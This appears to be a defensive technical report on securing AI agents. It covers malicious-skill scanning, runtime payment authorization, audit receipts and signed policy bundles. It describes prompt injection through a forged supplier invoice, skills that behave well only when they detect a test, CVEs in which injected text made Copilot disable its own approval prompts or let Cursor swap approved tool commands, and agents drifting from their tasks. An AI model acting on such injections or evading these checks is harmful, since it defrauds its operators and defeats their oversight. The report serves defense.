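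To test SkillDetonate on real malware, Ji and colleagues used 622 malicious skills from another collection, all with effects they could reproduce in a Linux sandbox. They compared SkillDetonate with Cisco's scanner and with an agent that they simply asked whether each skill was malicious. The table gives the share of skills each method detected.

| Method | Original | Rewritten | Concealed until run |
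|---|---|---|---|
| Cisco's scanner | 98.6% | 10.1% | 9.6% |
| Asking an agent | 84.1% | 79.4% | 56.6% |
| SkillDetonate | 87.6% | 83.8% | 90.5% |

Cisco's scanner was the best of the three on undisguised skills but by far the worst on disguised ones. It is also faster than SkillDetonate, taking about 21 seconds per skill compared with 153. A marketplace could reasonably use both.

On a separate benchmark of artificial attacks, SkillDetonate detected 97% of malicious skills and wrongly flagged 2% of harmless ones. The 2% is a rough estimate because it comes from only three false alarms among 150 skills. Ji and colleagues did not measure false alarms on a real marketplace. If the rate held on a marketplace with 40,000 harmless skills, SkillDetonate would wrongly flag about 800 of them.

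Most of the real malicious skills that SkillDetonate missed contained a harmful instruction that the agent read but did not follow during the test. Others needed a server or an account that the sandbox did not provide. A skill can also be written to behave well when the agent identifies its environment as a test. Ji and colleagues accept that no test environment is guaranteed to reveal every hidden behaviour. A skill that passed the test could therefore do something on the wholesaler's machine that it never did in the sandbox, even if a signature confirmed that its files were identical.

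Ji and colleagues suggest recording a digest when a scanner examines a skill and checking it again before each run. This would catch skills that unpack new instructions after the scan, but not the rewritten skills, whose files stay the same after the scan. It would also block legitimate skills that update themselves.

### The agent acts on text that nobody signed

An agent is still vulnerable to prompt injection even if its vendor is honest, its build is clean and its skills are harmless. For example, an invoice in a listed supplier's name might give an attacker's bank details as the supplier's new ones, and the agent might then ask to pay 640 euros into that account.

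The installer could repeat all its checks at that moment, and they would all pass, because the program, system prompt, skills, tool definitions and model weights have not changed since installation. The invoice is not in the manifest because it did not exist when the vendor signed the release. If the agent saves the new account number in its memory, it may use the number again for later invoices, and the saved entry is not in the manifest either. Only a check on the payment itself, such as the gateway comparing the account number with the supplier list, can stop the transfer.

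The vendor could add a line to the system prompt telling the agent to ignore changes of bank details in invoices. A signature would protect that line from editing but could not make the model follow it. Using a second model to look for hostile text does not remove the difficulty, because attackers can deceive that model too. In their review of earlier research, Ji and colleagues describe this as a recurring weakness of such guards.

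Suppliers could also sign their invoices. This would stop an attacker who only pretends to be a supplier, and it might be worth the trouble for bank details. But an attacker who broke into the supplier's accounting system could get a valid signature on a false account number, much as the TanStack attacker got valid provenance. The agent also has to read text from people whose keys the wholesaler does not know, such as new suppliers.

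### What signing contributed in the TanStack case

Defenders of signing can accept all of this because their claim is narrower. Nesbitt argues that signing has no visible benefit until someone compromises a server or replaces a file, when it determines whether the client refuses the installation. Signing can block substituted files, narrow the list of suspects after an attack and help people find affected installations. The TanStack attack was an unusually hard test of these benefits because the malicious packages had genuine provenance.

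A signature can reveal changes made to a file after signing, but this did not help in the TanStack case because the attacker changed the files before they were signed. It would have helped in a case Nesbitt cites, the attack on Codecov, a company that makes testing tools. Someone altered a Codecov script in storage after the build had finished, and comparing the stored file with the signed output of the build would have revealed the change. Digests gave TanStack's customers more limited protection, since a system that accepted only files recorded before the evening of the attack would not have installed the new versions.

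Signing helped narrow down the source of the attack. Seven maintainers could publish TanStack's packages, so an attack through a stolen password would have left seven accounts to investigate. Instead, the evidence led to the release workflow, and GitHub Advisory Database's *Malware in @tanstack/\* packages exfiltrates cloud credentials, GitHub tokens, and SSH keys* (2026) identifies the two runs that published the malware. Some of this evidence came from GitHub's and npm's ordinary records, which would have existed without signed provenance.

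The provenance also pointed to a workflow that nobody had modified, but the attacker got in through a weakness in a different one. About 50 minutes after the first publication, a maintainer removed other team members' rights to change the code, in case their machines had been compromised. TanStack lists the discovery of the entry point at 21:30, more than two hours after the first publication.

Finding affected installations worked best. TanStack scanned all 295 of its packages and confirmed that 42 were affected. The GitHub Advisory Database lists the malicious versions and gives instructions for inspecting a package without running it. A company that kept a record of installed versions could search it for matches. Version numbers were enough because every malicious package had a new one. Digests would have mattered more if an attacker had replaced a file without changing its version.

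After the malicious versions were identified, TanStack could not remove most of them from the registry, because npm does not let publishers remove a package that others depend on. TanStack had to wait for npm's security team to do it, and customers could still install the malware in the meantime.

Knowing which machines had installed the malware did not undo the theft of credentials. According to the *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* (2026) by Grafana Labs, a monitoring software company, the malware ran on the company's build machines at 19:21 UTC, within about a minute of its first publication. Grafana Labs replaced the stolen credentials but missed one. Three days later, an attacker used that credential to begin copying the company's code repositories, and then demanded a ransom, which Grafana Labs refused to pay.

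## Checking each action while the agent runs

A stolen or misused credential does less damage when its holder still needs permission for each action. At the wholesaler, the agent has to ask the payment gateway for every payment. On Tuesday morning, with nothing yet spent, it asks to pay a listed supplier 300 euros:

1. The harness passes the model's tool call to the gateway, which is its only route to the bank.
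2. The gateway converts the call into a canonical action, which has a fixed set of fields and one way of writing each value, and computes its digest.
3. The gateway looks up the agent's grant, the current version of the wholesaler's rules and the total spent today.
4. The policy decision point allows the payment. The gateway reserves 300 euros and stores the decision.
5. The gateway issues a permit, a signed token that works once, for this action only, and soon expires.
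6. The program that sends payments to the bank compares the permit with the payment, marks the permit as used and sends the money.
7. The gateway adds the bank's answer to its record.

The sequence combines features of several designs. *Faramesh* (Fatmi, 2026) describes the permit as part of a control layer for agents that use any kind of tool. *CATP* (Zhou, 2026) adds the rule that the checker must store its decision before allowing the action, and applies this rule to two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex.

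### The fields of a request

The gateway needs six pieces of information to decide:

```
request = (principal, chain, operation, target, arguments, context)
```

| Field | In the first payment | What could go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Principal | This running instance of the agent | The gateway could not find the right grant or tell two copies apart |
| Delegation chain | Finance manager, then agent | A worker could use authority that nobody gave it |
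| Operation | Pay | Permission to look up an order could also cover a payment |
| Target | The supplier's account number | An attacker could use the supplier's name with another account |
| Arguments | 300 euros, invoice 7041 | The gateway could not apply a limit |
| Context | The time, the policy version, the total spent today | The gateway could not apply an expiry date or a daily total |

The agent should supply only the operation, target and arguments. In *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* (Oswal and Cadeddu, 2026), the principal comes from the authenticated connection, because an agent that names itself in the request can choose whose authority it uses. The gateway should likewise read the total from its own database.

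Surapani and colleagues use a similar tuple that also includes the delegated scope and evidence of which content led to the request. With that evidence, the gateway could refuse an account number that the agent copied from an emailed invoice.

### Converting a call without changing its meaning

The conversion should give the same result for "300" and "300.00", since both mean the same payment. It should reject "1.000", because it means one thousand in German notation and one in English.

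Fatmi reports that 10,000 conversions of equivalent input all produced the same digest. But the paper's example also removes a trailing space from an email's text. This hardly matters in an email, but it could change the meaning of a file in which spaces matter.

Zhou found a similar fault in CATP's adapter for Codex. One command gave a printing program the single argument "a b", and another gave it two arguments, "a" and "b". The program prints "a b" for the first and "ab" for the second. The adapter joined the arguments with spaces, so both commands became the same canonical action with the same digest. After that, neither a policy nor an auditor can distinguish them. Zhou used made-up inputs and did not show that an attacker could exploit the fault through Codex itself.

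A gateway can limit the damage from a faulty conversion by executing the canonical action instead of the original call. *Runtime Authorization of Self-Generated Subgoals in Long-Horizon Tool-Using AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) requires the adapter to carry out only the exact normalized action that the checker approved. The conversion could still produce the wrong payment, but the gateway would have checked the payment it sent.

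### Writing the rule in Cedar

Cedar and Rego are languages for writing authorization rules separately from the program that enforces them. Rego belongs to Open Policy Agent, an open-source policy engine. Oswal and Cadeddu use Cedar in their system. The wholesaler's rule could look like this in Cedar, with amounts in cents:

```
permit (
  principal == Agent::"accounts-payable-1",
  action == Action::"pay",
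  resource in AccountGroup::"approved-suppliers"
)
when {
  context.amount_cents > 0 &&
  context.spent_cents + context.amount_cents <= 100000
};
```

The first three conditions cover who is asking, the operation and the target. The last two require a positive amount and a total of at most 1,000 euros. For the 300-euro payment, the engine calculates 0 + 30,000 = 30,000 cents, which is within the limit. Later that day the agent asks to pay 800 euros to another listed supplier. The total would be 30,000 + 80,000 = 110,000 cents, or 1,100 euros, so the gateway refuses the payment and the total stays at 300 euros. A limit of 1,000 euros per payment would have allowed both.

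Cedar does not remember earlier requests. The gateway has to supply `spent_cents` each time, and the rule works only if that number is correct.

### Updating the total with the decision

Suppose that on another day the agent sends two requests for 600 euros at almost the same moment, and the gateway checks each one before it updates the total:

| Step | First request | Second request | Stored total |
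|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reads a total of 0 | | 0 |
| 2 | | Reads a total of 0 | 0 |
| 3 | Passes, writes 600 | | 600 |
| 4 | | Passes, writes 600 | 600 |

The agent has now spent 1,200 euros, and the database shows 600. The gateway has to check and update the total in one transaction, which the database completes as a unit before it lets another request change the same total. A single database command can do both:

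```
UPDATE budget
SET spent_cents = spent_cents + 60000
WHERE grant_id = 'ap-1' AND day = '2026-10-06'
  AND spent_cents + 60000 <= 100000;
```

The first request raises the total to 600 euros. For the second, no row meets the condition, so the gateway refuses it. The full policy check should run in the same transaction.

The gateway should count the amount when it approves the payment, before the bank confirms it. If the bank rejects the payment, the gateway can subtract the amount. If the bank doesn't answer, the amount should stay reserved until someone finds out whether the payment went through.

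Faramesh uses an atomic step for a related problem, the same request arriving twice. It keeps one entry for each action's digest, and only one process can finalize that entry. Fatmi sent a million copies of one request through 64 parallel workers and observed no double execution. This does not limit total spending, because two different payments have different digests. It could also block a legitimate payment. If a supplier sends two invoices for 300 euros, the system will treat the second payment as a repeat unless the canonical action includes the invoice number.

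Zhu and Wang also use single-use reservations, but they represent resources as a list of names and make no claim about amounts. Surapani and colleagues identify limits on combined actions as one of the main unsolved problems in agent authorization. Enforcing a daily limit in one database is a solved problem, but enforcing limits is much harder when actions in several systems add up to something the user never approved.

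### Refusing by default

Under default denial, the gateway refuses any action that no rule permits. Cedar works this way automatically, while a Rego author normally writes a line that sets the answer to false unless a rule makes it true.

When an agent attempts an action that nobody anticipated, Oswal and Cadeddu's system refuses it and records the type of action, so that an operator can decide whether to write a rule for it. It keeps one row for each type, because an agent may retry a refused action often enough to fill a log with separate entries. It stores parameter names but not their values, which might be confidential.

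CATP, by contrast, allows a tool call that matches no rule. Zhou tested a rule against writing to a folder named "secrets". The rule blocked Claude Code, whose file-writing tool has a separate field for the path. It did not block Codex, which puts the path inside the text of a patch, where the rule could not match it. A policy that refused everything except writes to approved folders would have stopped both.

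The gateway also has to refuse actions when it cannot reach its policy or its database. An outage in the control system therefore stops every agent that depends on it, a drawback Oswal and Cadeddu accept.

### The time between the check and the payment

A correct decision can become wrong a few seconds later. The agent might change the account number after approval, or the wholesaler might remove the supplier from its list. Faramesh's permit therefore contains the digest of the action, the policy version and a digest of the relevant state. If any of these no longer matches, the program responsible for the action does not carry it out.

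Fatmi tried to get around this check by calling the tool directly, using a different client library and reusing a permit for another action. All 10,000 attempts of each kind failed, as did all 50,000 attempts with an outdated policy. The tests used a program that Fatmi built to demand a permit, whereas an ordinary bank interface would accept any request with a valid token. The wholesaler therefore has to put the permit check in the only program that holds the token.

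One of Fatmi's figures is hard to reconcile with these results. By the paper's definition of the measure, 0.07% of execution attempts ran without a valid permit even without deliberate bypass attempts. Fatmi attributes them to faults and malformed requests deliberately introduced in the test, but they still seem to conflict with the claim that the control cannot be bypassed.

Zhu and Wang's system cancels outstanding reservations whenever the policy or relevant state changes. If the agent repeats a request under the same identifier, it gets the stored answer, but if it has changed the content, the system refuses the request. Oswal and Cadeddu's system also checks an emergency stop on every request, so an operator can halt an agent at its next action without waiting for its credential to expire. None of these measures can recall a payment already sent to the bank.

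### Choosing where to enforce the rules

Surapani and colleagues compare six places for an enforcement point. A check close to the model has more information about the task but is easier to avoid, while a check close to the protected resource is stronger but knows less about why the agent is acting. Three of the options for the wholesaler are:

| Location | What it can check | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
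| The agent's own process | The task, the tool and its arguments | The agent's code may change or skip the check |
| A tool gateway | The account, the amount and the daily total | It may not know what text led to the request |
| The operating system | Files, programs and network connections | It cannot tell a permitted payment from a forbidden one |

Oswal and Cadeddu object that a check that runs inside the agent's process fails along with the agent, and that the same team changes both under the same pressure. They consider such a check sufficient when the agent has a small, fixed set of actions, works within one organization and never has to prove to an outsider what it did.

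CATP's checker is a separate program, but it works only if the coding agent calls it and follows its decision. Zhou tested this with fixed tool calls instead of calls chosen by a model. Both agents followed the checker's decision in all eight cases, and no refused action left a file behind. But when Zhou's logging program held back the checker's output until the checker had finished, Codex missed the refusal.

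The wholesaler should combine a gateway with restrictions in the operating system. If the operating system allows the agent to connect only to the gateway, the agent cannot reach the bank directly, and the gateway can check the amounts.

NVIDIA (2026) published its Open Agent Safety Platform on 28 September, describing it as an enforcement layer across software and hardware. Mint's *Nvidia's Open Agent Safety Platform could stop Hugging Face-style AI hacks* (2026) calls it a reference design that other companies can build products from. The platform's software component, OpenShell, is an open-source runtime that restricts an agent's files, processes, network connections and credentials.

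According to the news agency WAM's *Nvidia unveils security platform to stop AI agents from going rogue* (2026), a second component, Sentry, runs on BlueField-4, a processor separate from the one that runs the agent. NVIDIA claims that Sentry can stop an agent within milliseconds when the agent tries to leave its software boundary. The separation is useful because an attacker who takes over the agent's operating system does not automatically control Sentry.

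Mint also reports that an NVIDIA vice-president, Justin Boitano, claimed the platform could have prevented the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. NVIDIA sells the platform, and nobody used it in that incident. For the wholesaler, the platform could help block the agent from reaching the bank, but the controls in these accounts do not include a daily payment total. An 800-euro payment over a permitted connection would not break a network rule, so the gateway would still have to refuse it.

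### How long the checks take

| Design | What the test timed | Median time |
|---|---|---|
| Faramesh | Converting, deciding and recording inside a running program | 2.24 ms |
| CATP | Loading and applying a policy and saving the records to disk | 85 ms |
| Zhu and Wang | Checking an action, then committing it | 0.02 ms, then 0.04 ms |

All three tests ran on a single computer, so they leave out the network delay between an agent and a gateway. They also timed different work, so the table doesn't show which design is fastest. The slowest 5% of Faramesh's decisions took more than 9.6 milliseconds. Oswal and Cadeddu describe a system used in a few private pilots but publish no measurements.

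Starting the checking program at every tool call adds about 145 milliseconds to CATP's 85 milliseconds. A coding agent that made 1,000 calls would therefore spend almost four minutes on checks. The delay would hardly matter for a few dozen supplier payments a day.

Oswal and Cadeddu identify another source of delay. Requests have to queue if each record must contain the previous record's digest and the system signs each record before it answers. The system can answer sooner by saving the decision first and signing it a little later. Oswal and Cadeddu treat this as a security choice, because anyone who controls the database could change the decision unnoticed until it is signed.

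### Records that an outsider can verify

Suppose an auditor asks whether the gateway really approved the 300-euro payment under the rules of that day. A signed note saying "payment allowed" would identify the signer but would leave most of the question open. Zhou requires a record to contain or establish the following:

- The policy that applied at the moment of the decision, as a digest. The receipt has to copy this digest from the stored decision, because the policy file may have changed since.
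- The complete canonical action. In one of Zhou's tests, two different actions had the same 200-character summary.
- The phase, meaning whether the entry describes a decision before the action or a result after it.
- The signer. The auditor's trust root must already contain the signer's public key.
- The storage order. Each entry contains the digest of the previous one, and the checker saves the decision before it gives permission.

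Zhou then tested whether CATP's verification program compared all these parts. With a valid test key, Zhou signed one correct receipt and produced 12 faulty combinations of receipt and evidence. The program accepted five of these, in which the decision, tool, reason, rule or time differed from the stored entry. It would have accepted a receipt recording that the checker had allowed an action when the log showed a refusal. After Zhou added the missing comparisons, the program rejected all 12.

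A chain of digests does not reveal whether someone has deleted its newest entries. Zhou created a log of 600 entries and kept a checkpoint of the first 400 elsewhere. The checkpoint exposed a cut to 350 entries but not a cut to 550. A public transparency log could hold such checkpoints, but CATP only prepares them, so the operator has to arrange publication.

The auditor still has to trust the machine that made the record. A signature cannot prove that the checker saved its decision before the payment, or that the payment took place. The wholesaler's bank statement is better evidence of the payment.

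*RER Run Artifact Format* (Cardillo, 2026) proposes a signed record of a whole run. The record begins with an "envelope" that lists the permitted models and tools and can set a maximum number of steps, a spending limit in dollars and an expiry time. Next comes a chain of events that records each model call, tool call and policy decision. Anyone with the public key can run seven checks on the file without the operator's software. The operator can withhold confidential content and leave its digest in the chain.

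This format gives an auditor more context than a receipt for one payment, but it is weaker evidence of permission. The same key signs the envelope and the finished record, so whoever controls the runtime can write both. Cardillo acknowledges that a runtime could record events that never happened or omit events before signing. The seven checks do not compare the events with the limits, so a run that exceeded its spending limit could still pass. The proposal is an individual submission to the IETF, not a standard, and the current draft expires on 14 December 2026.

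A verifier is useful only if someone confirms that it works. Oswal and Cadeddu disclose that one of their verifiers showed a ready status for 50 days while verifying nothing.

### When the agent sets its own goals

An agent with a backlog of invoices might give itself the goal of emptying the mailbox and stop matching invoices to purchase orders. Each payment could still go to a listed supplier and stay within the daily limit, so the gateway would allow it, even though the agent was no longer doing the task the wholesaler gave it.

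Zhu and Wang's method checks a new goal before the agent may act on it. The user first approves a structured contract for the whole task. The contract specifies which sequences of actions are allowed, which resources the agent may use, what it must do along the way and what counts as success. The agent's own explanation of a goal does not authorize that goal.

In one of their examples, an agent repairs a failed software deployment. It may select an unreviewed version and may direct public traffic to a version, but if it does both, it has to record a review in between. After selecting the unreviewed version, the agent proposes a new goal of getting the public site to respond, with no review. An ordinary list of allowed actions would accept this plan because every action is on the list. Zhu and Wang's checker applies this condition:

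```
K_new ⊆ K_parent ∩ { u : t followed by u is in L }
```

L is the set of action sequences that the contract allows, and t is the sequence of actions the agent has already taken. K_parent contains the sequences the agent can still take under the current goal, and K_new contains those that the new goal would allow. Here t is "select", and K_new contains "direct traffic". Because L does not contain "select, direct traffic", the checker rejects the new goal before any traffic moves.

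The new goal also must not use additional resources, drop a required step or replace the success condition with an easier one. Each external action needs its own check, even under an approved goal.

Zhu and Wang tested 48 pairs of workflows, each with one version that stayed within the task and one that departed from it. The full method let all 48 harmless versions finish and stopped all 48 departures. A list of allowed actions let 33 of the 48 departures reach a forbidden result. A stronger alternative, which checked complete sequences of actions, prevented every forbidden result but let 11 departures through. Most of these used extra resources or relied on outdated approvals.

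These are good results on cases that Zhu and Wang built themselves, with rules the checker could read exactly. They don't measure how often a model would propose a bad goal. Someone also has to write the contract, which is feasible for matching and paying invoices but much harder for a request like "find out why sales fell".

Parallel work adds another difficulty because the checker has to examine every possible order of the actions. Two subgoals with five separate actions each can interleave in 10!/(5! × 5!) = 252 ways, just under the checker's limit of 256. With six actions each, there are 924 ways, so the checker blocks the combined plan unless the agent fixes enough of the order in advance.

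## Signing the policies that the runtime enforces

The payment gateway is only as reliable as the rules it reads. Suppose someone gains access to its disk and raises the daily limit in the Cedar rule from 100000 cents (1,000 euros) to 1000000 (10,000 euros). The agent then asks to pay 4,000 euros to a listed supplier. The gateway adds up the day's payments correctly, finds the new total within the altered limit and allows the payment. It also keeps an accurate record, including a digest of the policy it applied. An auditor would notice the problem only by comparing that digest with that of the policy the wholesaler had approved.

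The gateway relies on tool definitions and caller identities in the same way. If someone relabels the payment tool as a lookup tool, the gateway may apply the rule for lookups, which has no spending limit. If someone edits the table that matches connections to agents, a worker could use the accounts-payable agent's grant. Runtime authorization cannot detect these changes because it assumes the policy, definitions and identities are correct.

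Signing can protect the inputs that are files, but not the day's running total, which changes with every payment. Someone who could reset `spent_cents` to zero every hour could overspend without changing the limit.

### Two vulnerabilities in coding assistants

In August 2025, Microsoft disclosed a flaw in GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, and in the editor Visual Studio. MITRE's *GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2025), the official record of CVE-2025-53773, rates the flaw's severity at 7.8 out of 10 and lists Visual Studio 2022 version 17.14.12 as the first with a fix. The record describes the flaw only as a command injection that let an attacker run code on the user's machine. It links to a fuller account by the flaw's finder, Embrace The Red's *GitHub Copilot*, which explains that in the related editor VS Code, hostile text could lead the assistant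 to edit the project's settings file and switch itself into a mode that let it act without asking for approval.

If the editor had accepted only settings signed by the developer's employer, it would have rejected the altered file. This works only if the assistant cannot use the signing key, and a program that runs with the developer's privileges often can. Signing would not have stopped the assistant from following the injected prompt, but the user could still have refused its actions. For a file that a developer edits several times a day, it is simpler to stop the assistant from writing to it.

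The second flaw, CVE-2025-54136, affected Cursor, an AI code editor. Cursor connects to tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for giving agents access to outside programs. A configuration file holds the command that starts each tool, and Cursor asks the user to approve the tool before it first runs. According to MITRE's *Cursor's Modification of MCP Server Definitions Bypasses Manual Re-approvals* (2025), an attacker could replace the command after the user approved it, and Cursor would run the new one without a warning. The attacker needed either permission to change the shared project or a way to write files on the user's machine.

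Charikov, Zaikin and Vanunu (2025), in *CVE-2025-54136*, traced the flaw to Cursor storing each approval under the tool's name without checking whether the command or its arguments had changed. Cursor fixed this in version 1.3, thirteen days after receiving their report. In their tests of the fixed version, any change to the configuration, even an added space, triggered a new approval request.

An approval that included a digest of the tool's configuration would have had the same effect. A publisher's signature would have helped less, because a colleague with permission to change the project might also have a signing key that the team accepts. The user needed to know whether the command had changed since they approved it, no matter who changed it.

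Binding approvals to content has limits too. If the approved command starts a script stored in another file, the script can change while the command stays the same, so the digest has to cover the script as well. Frequent approval requests for trivial edits may also teach users to approve them without reading. Binding also doesn't help if the command was already harmful when the user first approved it.

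### Microsoft's proposal for signed policy bundles

The wholesaler can protect its payment rules by distributing them as a policy bundle, a versioned package of the rules that a runtime enforces on agents. Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit, an open-source set of components for controlling what agents do, has the most detailed design for such bundles for agents.

When Microsoft (2026) announced the toolkit in April, it included signature checks for plugins but not for policy files. According to Microsoft's *ADR 0029* (2026), the toolkit loads any policy file that is valid YAML, a common format for configuration files. An attacker who can write to the policy folder can therefore change the rules for every agent in the deployment.

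ADR 0029 is an architecture decision record, a document that sets out a software project's design choice. Microsoft dated it 29 May 2026, and in June Microsoft's *Architecture Decision Records* still listed it as proposed, meaning under review. The index gives the same status to two earlier designs that ADR 0029 builds on and treats as accepted, one for finding publishers' keys and one for logging policies. The toolkit is a public preview, and Microsoft's *Agent Governance* warns that the toolkit's interfaces may change before general release.

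Under the proposal, a publisher puts the rule files in an archive with a manifest that lists a SHA-256 digest of each file. The publisher then signs the canonical manifest with Ed25519, a widely used signature scheme. The runtime's loader takes 17 steps to check the bundle, which fall into six groups:

| Group | Steps | What the loader does |
|---|---|---|
| Fetching | 1–2 | Downloads the archive and rejects unsafe file paths, links, unlisted files and excessive sizes |
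| Identity | 4–7 | Finds the publisher in the operator's trust file, checks the operator's revocations, fetches the publisher's keys and verifies the signature |
| Integrity | 3, 8, 13 | Computes the manifest's digest, compares every file with the manifest, and compares the bundle with the lockfile |
| Permitted scope | 9–10 | Determines what kinds of rules the bundle contains, whether this publisher may supply them, and whether the bundle is recent enough |
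| Log check | 11–12 | Finds the bundle in a transparency log, looks for a later revocation and, if the operator requires it, verifies the build provenance |
| Merging | 14–17 | Checks the bundles this one depends on, combines all the rules, records the load and passes the policy to the runtime |

A failure at any step stops the load, and the loader never applies part of a policy.

Suppose the wholesaler's finance department publishes its rules as version 2.1.0 of a bundle called "payment-limits". An attacker who changes the limit in the rule file must also replace and re-sign the manifest, and the loader accepts only signatures from keys the operator has listed.

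Those keys are in `trust.yaml`, which is empty by default, so a new installation accepts no bundles. For each publisher, the operator records fingerprints of the accepted public keys. The publisher can also list its keys on its web domain, and the loader then requires the signing key to appear in both places. An attacker who took over the domain could not add a key that the wholesaler would accept.

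The loader identifies a bundle by both its publisher and its name. It never searches several registries for a bare name, which prevents the dependency confusion described earlier.

### Working out what a bundle changes

A bundle's manifest declares which areas its rules affect, such as spending limits, network access or human approval. The loader does not rely on this declaration. It reads the rules, works out the areas for itself and compares them with the publisher's entry in the trust file:

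```
derived capabilities ⊆ allowed capabilities
```

A valid signature confirms that the publisher wrote the declaration, but the publisher may have lied or forgotten to update it. Suppose the wholesaler also uses a bundle from a tax consultant, whom it permits to add only content filters. A new version contains a spending limit of 10,000 euros, but its manifest still declares only filters. The loader finds the limit in the rules and refuses the bundle because the consultant may not set spending limits.

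A publisher could try to hide a rule in a section that the loader doesn't recognize, so the loader rejects any bundle containing such a section unless the operator has explicitly allowed unknown sections. Microsoft accepts that its developers must therefore update the loader whenever they introduce a new kind of rule.

The categories are broad. Once the wholesaler allows a publisher to change spending limits, the publisher can set a limit of 10 euros or 10 million. The finance department needs this permission to do its job, so the scope check would not catch a mistaken limit in the department's own bundle.

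The loader verifies the signature and the digests of the raw bytes before it interprets the YAML, because reading a complicated file from an untrusted source can itself be dangerous. This order also avoids inconsistent results when two programs read the same YAML differently. Even a trusted publisher can write rules that take too long to evaluate, so the design also limits the rules' number and complexity.

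### Combining denials from several bundles

The wholesaler now has two bundles that can conflict. For example, it might later trust the consultant to write permissions as well. The finance department's bundle denies payments to any account outside the supplier list, while the consultant's bundle might permit payments to the tax office. If the bundle loaded last took precedence, the consultant could override the denial without changing the finance department's files, and both signatures would remain valid.

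In Microsoft's design, the loader combines the denials from all bundles, including those that other bundles depend on, before it considers any permission:

```
allowed = at least one bundle permits the action
          and no bundle denies it
```

The loader rejects the whole set of bundles if any bundle removes or narrows a denial from another, so the gateway would refuse the tax payment until the finance department changed its own denial.

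This rule favors safety over availability. A publisher who can add denials can also stop the agent completely, for example by denying every payment. Microsoft's sample trust file therefore gives an outside community publisher no control over denials.

The design does not specify how to combine two numerical limits. If one bundle sets a daily limit of 1,000 euros and another sets 10,000, taking the lower figure would fit the rest of the design, but ADR 0029 does not require it. The wholesaler could avoid the ambiguity by writing its limit as a rule that denies any payment that would bring the day's total above 1,000 euros.

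The union also covers only the bundles that the gateway loads together. If version 2.2.0 of "payment-limits" leaves out a denial that was in version 2.1.0, that denial stops applying because the loader no longer reads the old version.

### Lockfiles and minimum versions

A server could offer one file as version 2.1.0 on Monday and a different file under the same version on Tuesday, both with valid signatures. To prevent a swap, when the wholesaler installs the bundle, the installer writes the bundle's digest into a lockfile, along with an identifier for the exact file it downloaded. The runtime then loads only that file. The lockfile also has to cover every bundle that "payment-limits" depends on.

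Microsoft adds a rule that nobody may register different contents in the log under the same publisher, name and version. A thief with the publisher's key therefore could not replace an existing version, such as 2.1.0, and would have to publish a new one, which the publisher could notice. The rule works only if the log or the installer enforces it.

A minimum accepted version in the trust file blocks rollback attacks, even on a new machine with no record of earlier bundles. For example, if version 2.0.0 allowed 5,000 euros a day and the finance department later lowered the limit, the operator can set the minimum to 2.1.0 to exclude the old version.

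Microsoft's sample files show a problem with setting one minimum version per publisher. The trust file gives Contoso, a fictional publisher, a minimum version of 1.2.0. The lockfile contains two Contoso bundles, a compliance policy at version 1.2.0 and a cost limit at version 0.4.1. The loader applies the same checks to both, so it would reject the cost limit. A minimum for each bundle would work better, because a company's bundles rarely share a version number.

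By default, the loader also refuses any bundle more than 365 days old. This stops a forgotten policy from running indefinitely, but someone at the wholesaler has to renew the bundle every year or the gateway will fail to load it.

### Two ways to revoke a policy

If the finance department discovers a mistake in version 2.1.0, it can post a signed revocation to the transparency log. The revocation gives one of four reasons: a compromised key, a compromised build, a policy error or deprecation. The department can sign it with a current key or with a recovery key that operators have listed in advance. The recovery key matters after a theft because the loader rejects a revocation signed only with a revoked key.

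The operator can also revoke a bundle or key without the publisher's cooperation by adding its digest to the trust file. If the tax consultant's private key leaks, the wholesaler can reject everything signed with it by changing one line in that file.

A revocation posted to the log is permanent, so a publisher who revokes the wrong bundle has to publish a new version. The loader never applies part of a policy, so if a bundle of denials is revoked, the whole load fails and the agent cannot run with only the permissions from the other bundles. The agent may stop until the wholesaler installs a replacement.

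Revocation is weaker for machines without a network connection. Microsoft lets them verify the log entry offline by storing an inclusion proof and the log's signed root in the lockfile. These show that the bundle was in the log at installation, but not whether it has been revoked since. Microsoft also presents the stored proof as a way for connected machines to avoid a log lookup at each load, but they would miss new revocations unless they still checked the log for them.

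A gateway that has already loaded its rules also keeps using them until it checks again. Microsoft recommends repeating the verification on a schedule, which would also reveal edits to a policy file on a running machine. If the wholesaler checked hourly, a false limit could go unnoticed for up to an hour.

### Sigstore's role and the unsigned trust file

In ADR 0029, Sigstore and SLSA records are evidence about a bundle but do not establish trust in it. The loader always requires an Ed25519 signature from a key in the trust file. By default, it also requires a log entry, for which the sample configuration uses Sigstore's Rekor. SLSA provenance is optional.

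According to SUSE's *Secure supply chain*, operators can configure Kubewarden, a policy engine for Kubernetes clusters, to run only policies that trusted parties have signed through Sigstore. Those parties need no long-lived key. Microsoft's publishers have to protect one, but they do not depend on Sigstore's certificate authority.

Every check in the design ultimately depends on the trust file, which is not yet signed. An attacker who can edit the file can add a key, sign a bundle that allows 10,000 euros a day, register the bundle in the public log and update the lockfile to match. All 17 steps would then pass.

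Microsoft expects operators to protect the trust file with file permissions, read-only system images or their usual configuration tools. The loader records the file's digest each time it starts, so an auditor could notice the change afterwards. Microsoft plans to add a signature to the trust file, verified with a separate key. The wholesaler would then have to protect that key from the same attacker, for example by building it into a read-only image.

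The design also lets the wholesaler's build system sign a statement containing the digests of the trust file and the lockfile. If the gateway verified this statement at startup, it would detect edits to either file. Microsoft leaves this check optional.

### Signed bundles in Open Policy Agent

Open Policy Agent (OPA), the engine behind the Rego language, already offers signed bundles with a much simpler design. OPA's *Bundles* explains that a signed bundle contains one additional file, which holds a signed token listing the other files and their digests. OPA verifies the token with a key that the operator has configured separately, then checks that the list matches the bundle's other files exactly and that every digest is correct.

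A bundle can contain data as well as rules, so the wholesaler could include its supplier list and protect it with the same signature. OPA can load a new bundle without restarting. In its sample configuration, OPA checks the server for updates every 10 to 20 seconds, so a changed supplier list would take effect quickly.

| | ADR 0029 | OPA |
|---|---|---|
| An old bundle with a valid signature | The loader refuses it if it is below the minimum version | Verification does not compare versions |
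| Who sets the bundle's scope | The operator, for each publisher | The bundle's own manifest, within which its contents must stay |
| Revocation | By the publisher or the operator | The operator replaces the key |
| A bundle that fails verification | The load fails | OPA keeps the previous bundle and reports an error |
| No verification settings | No bundle loads | OPA accepts unsigned bundles |

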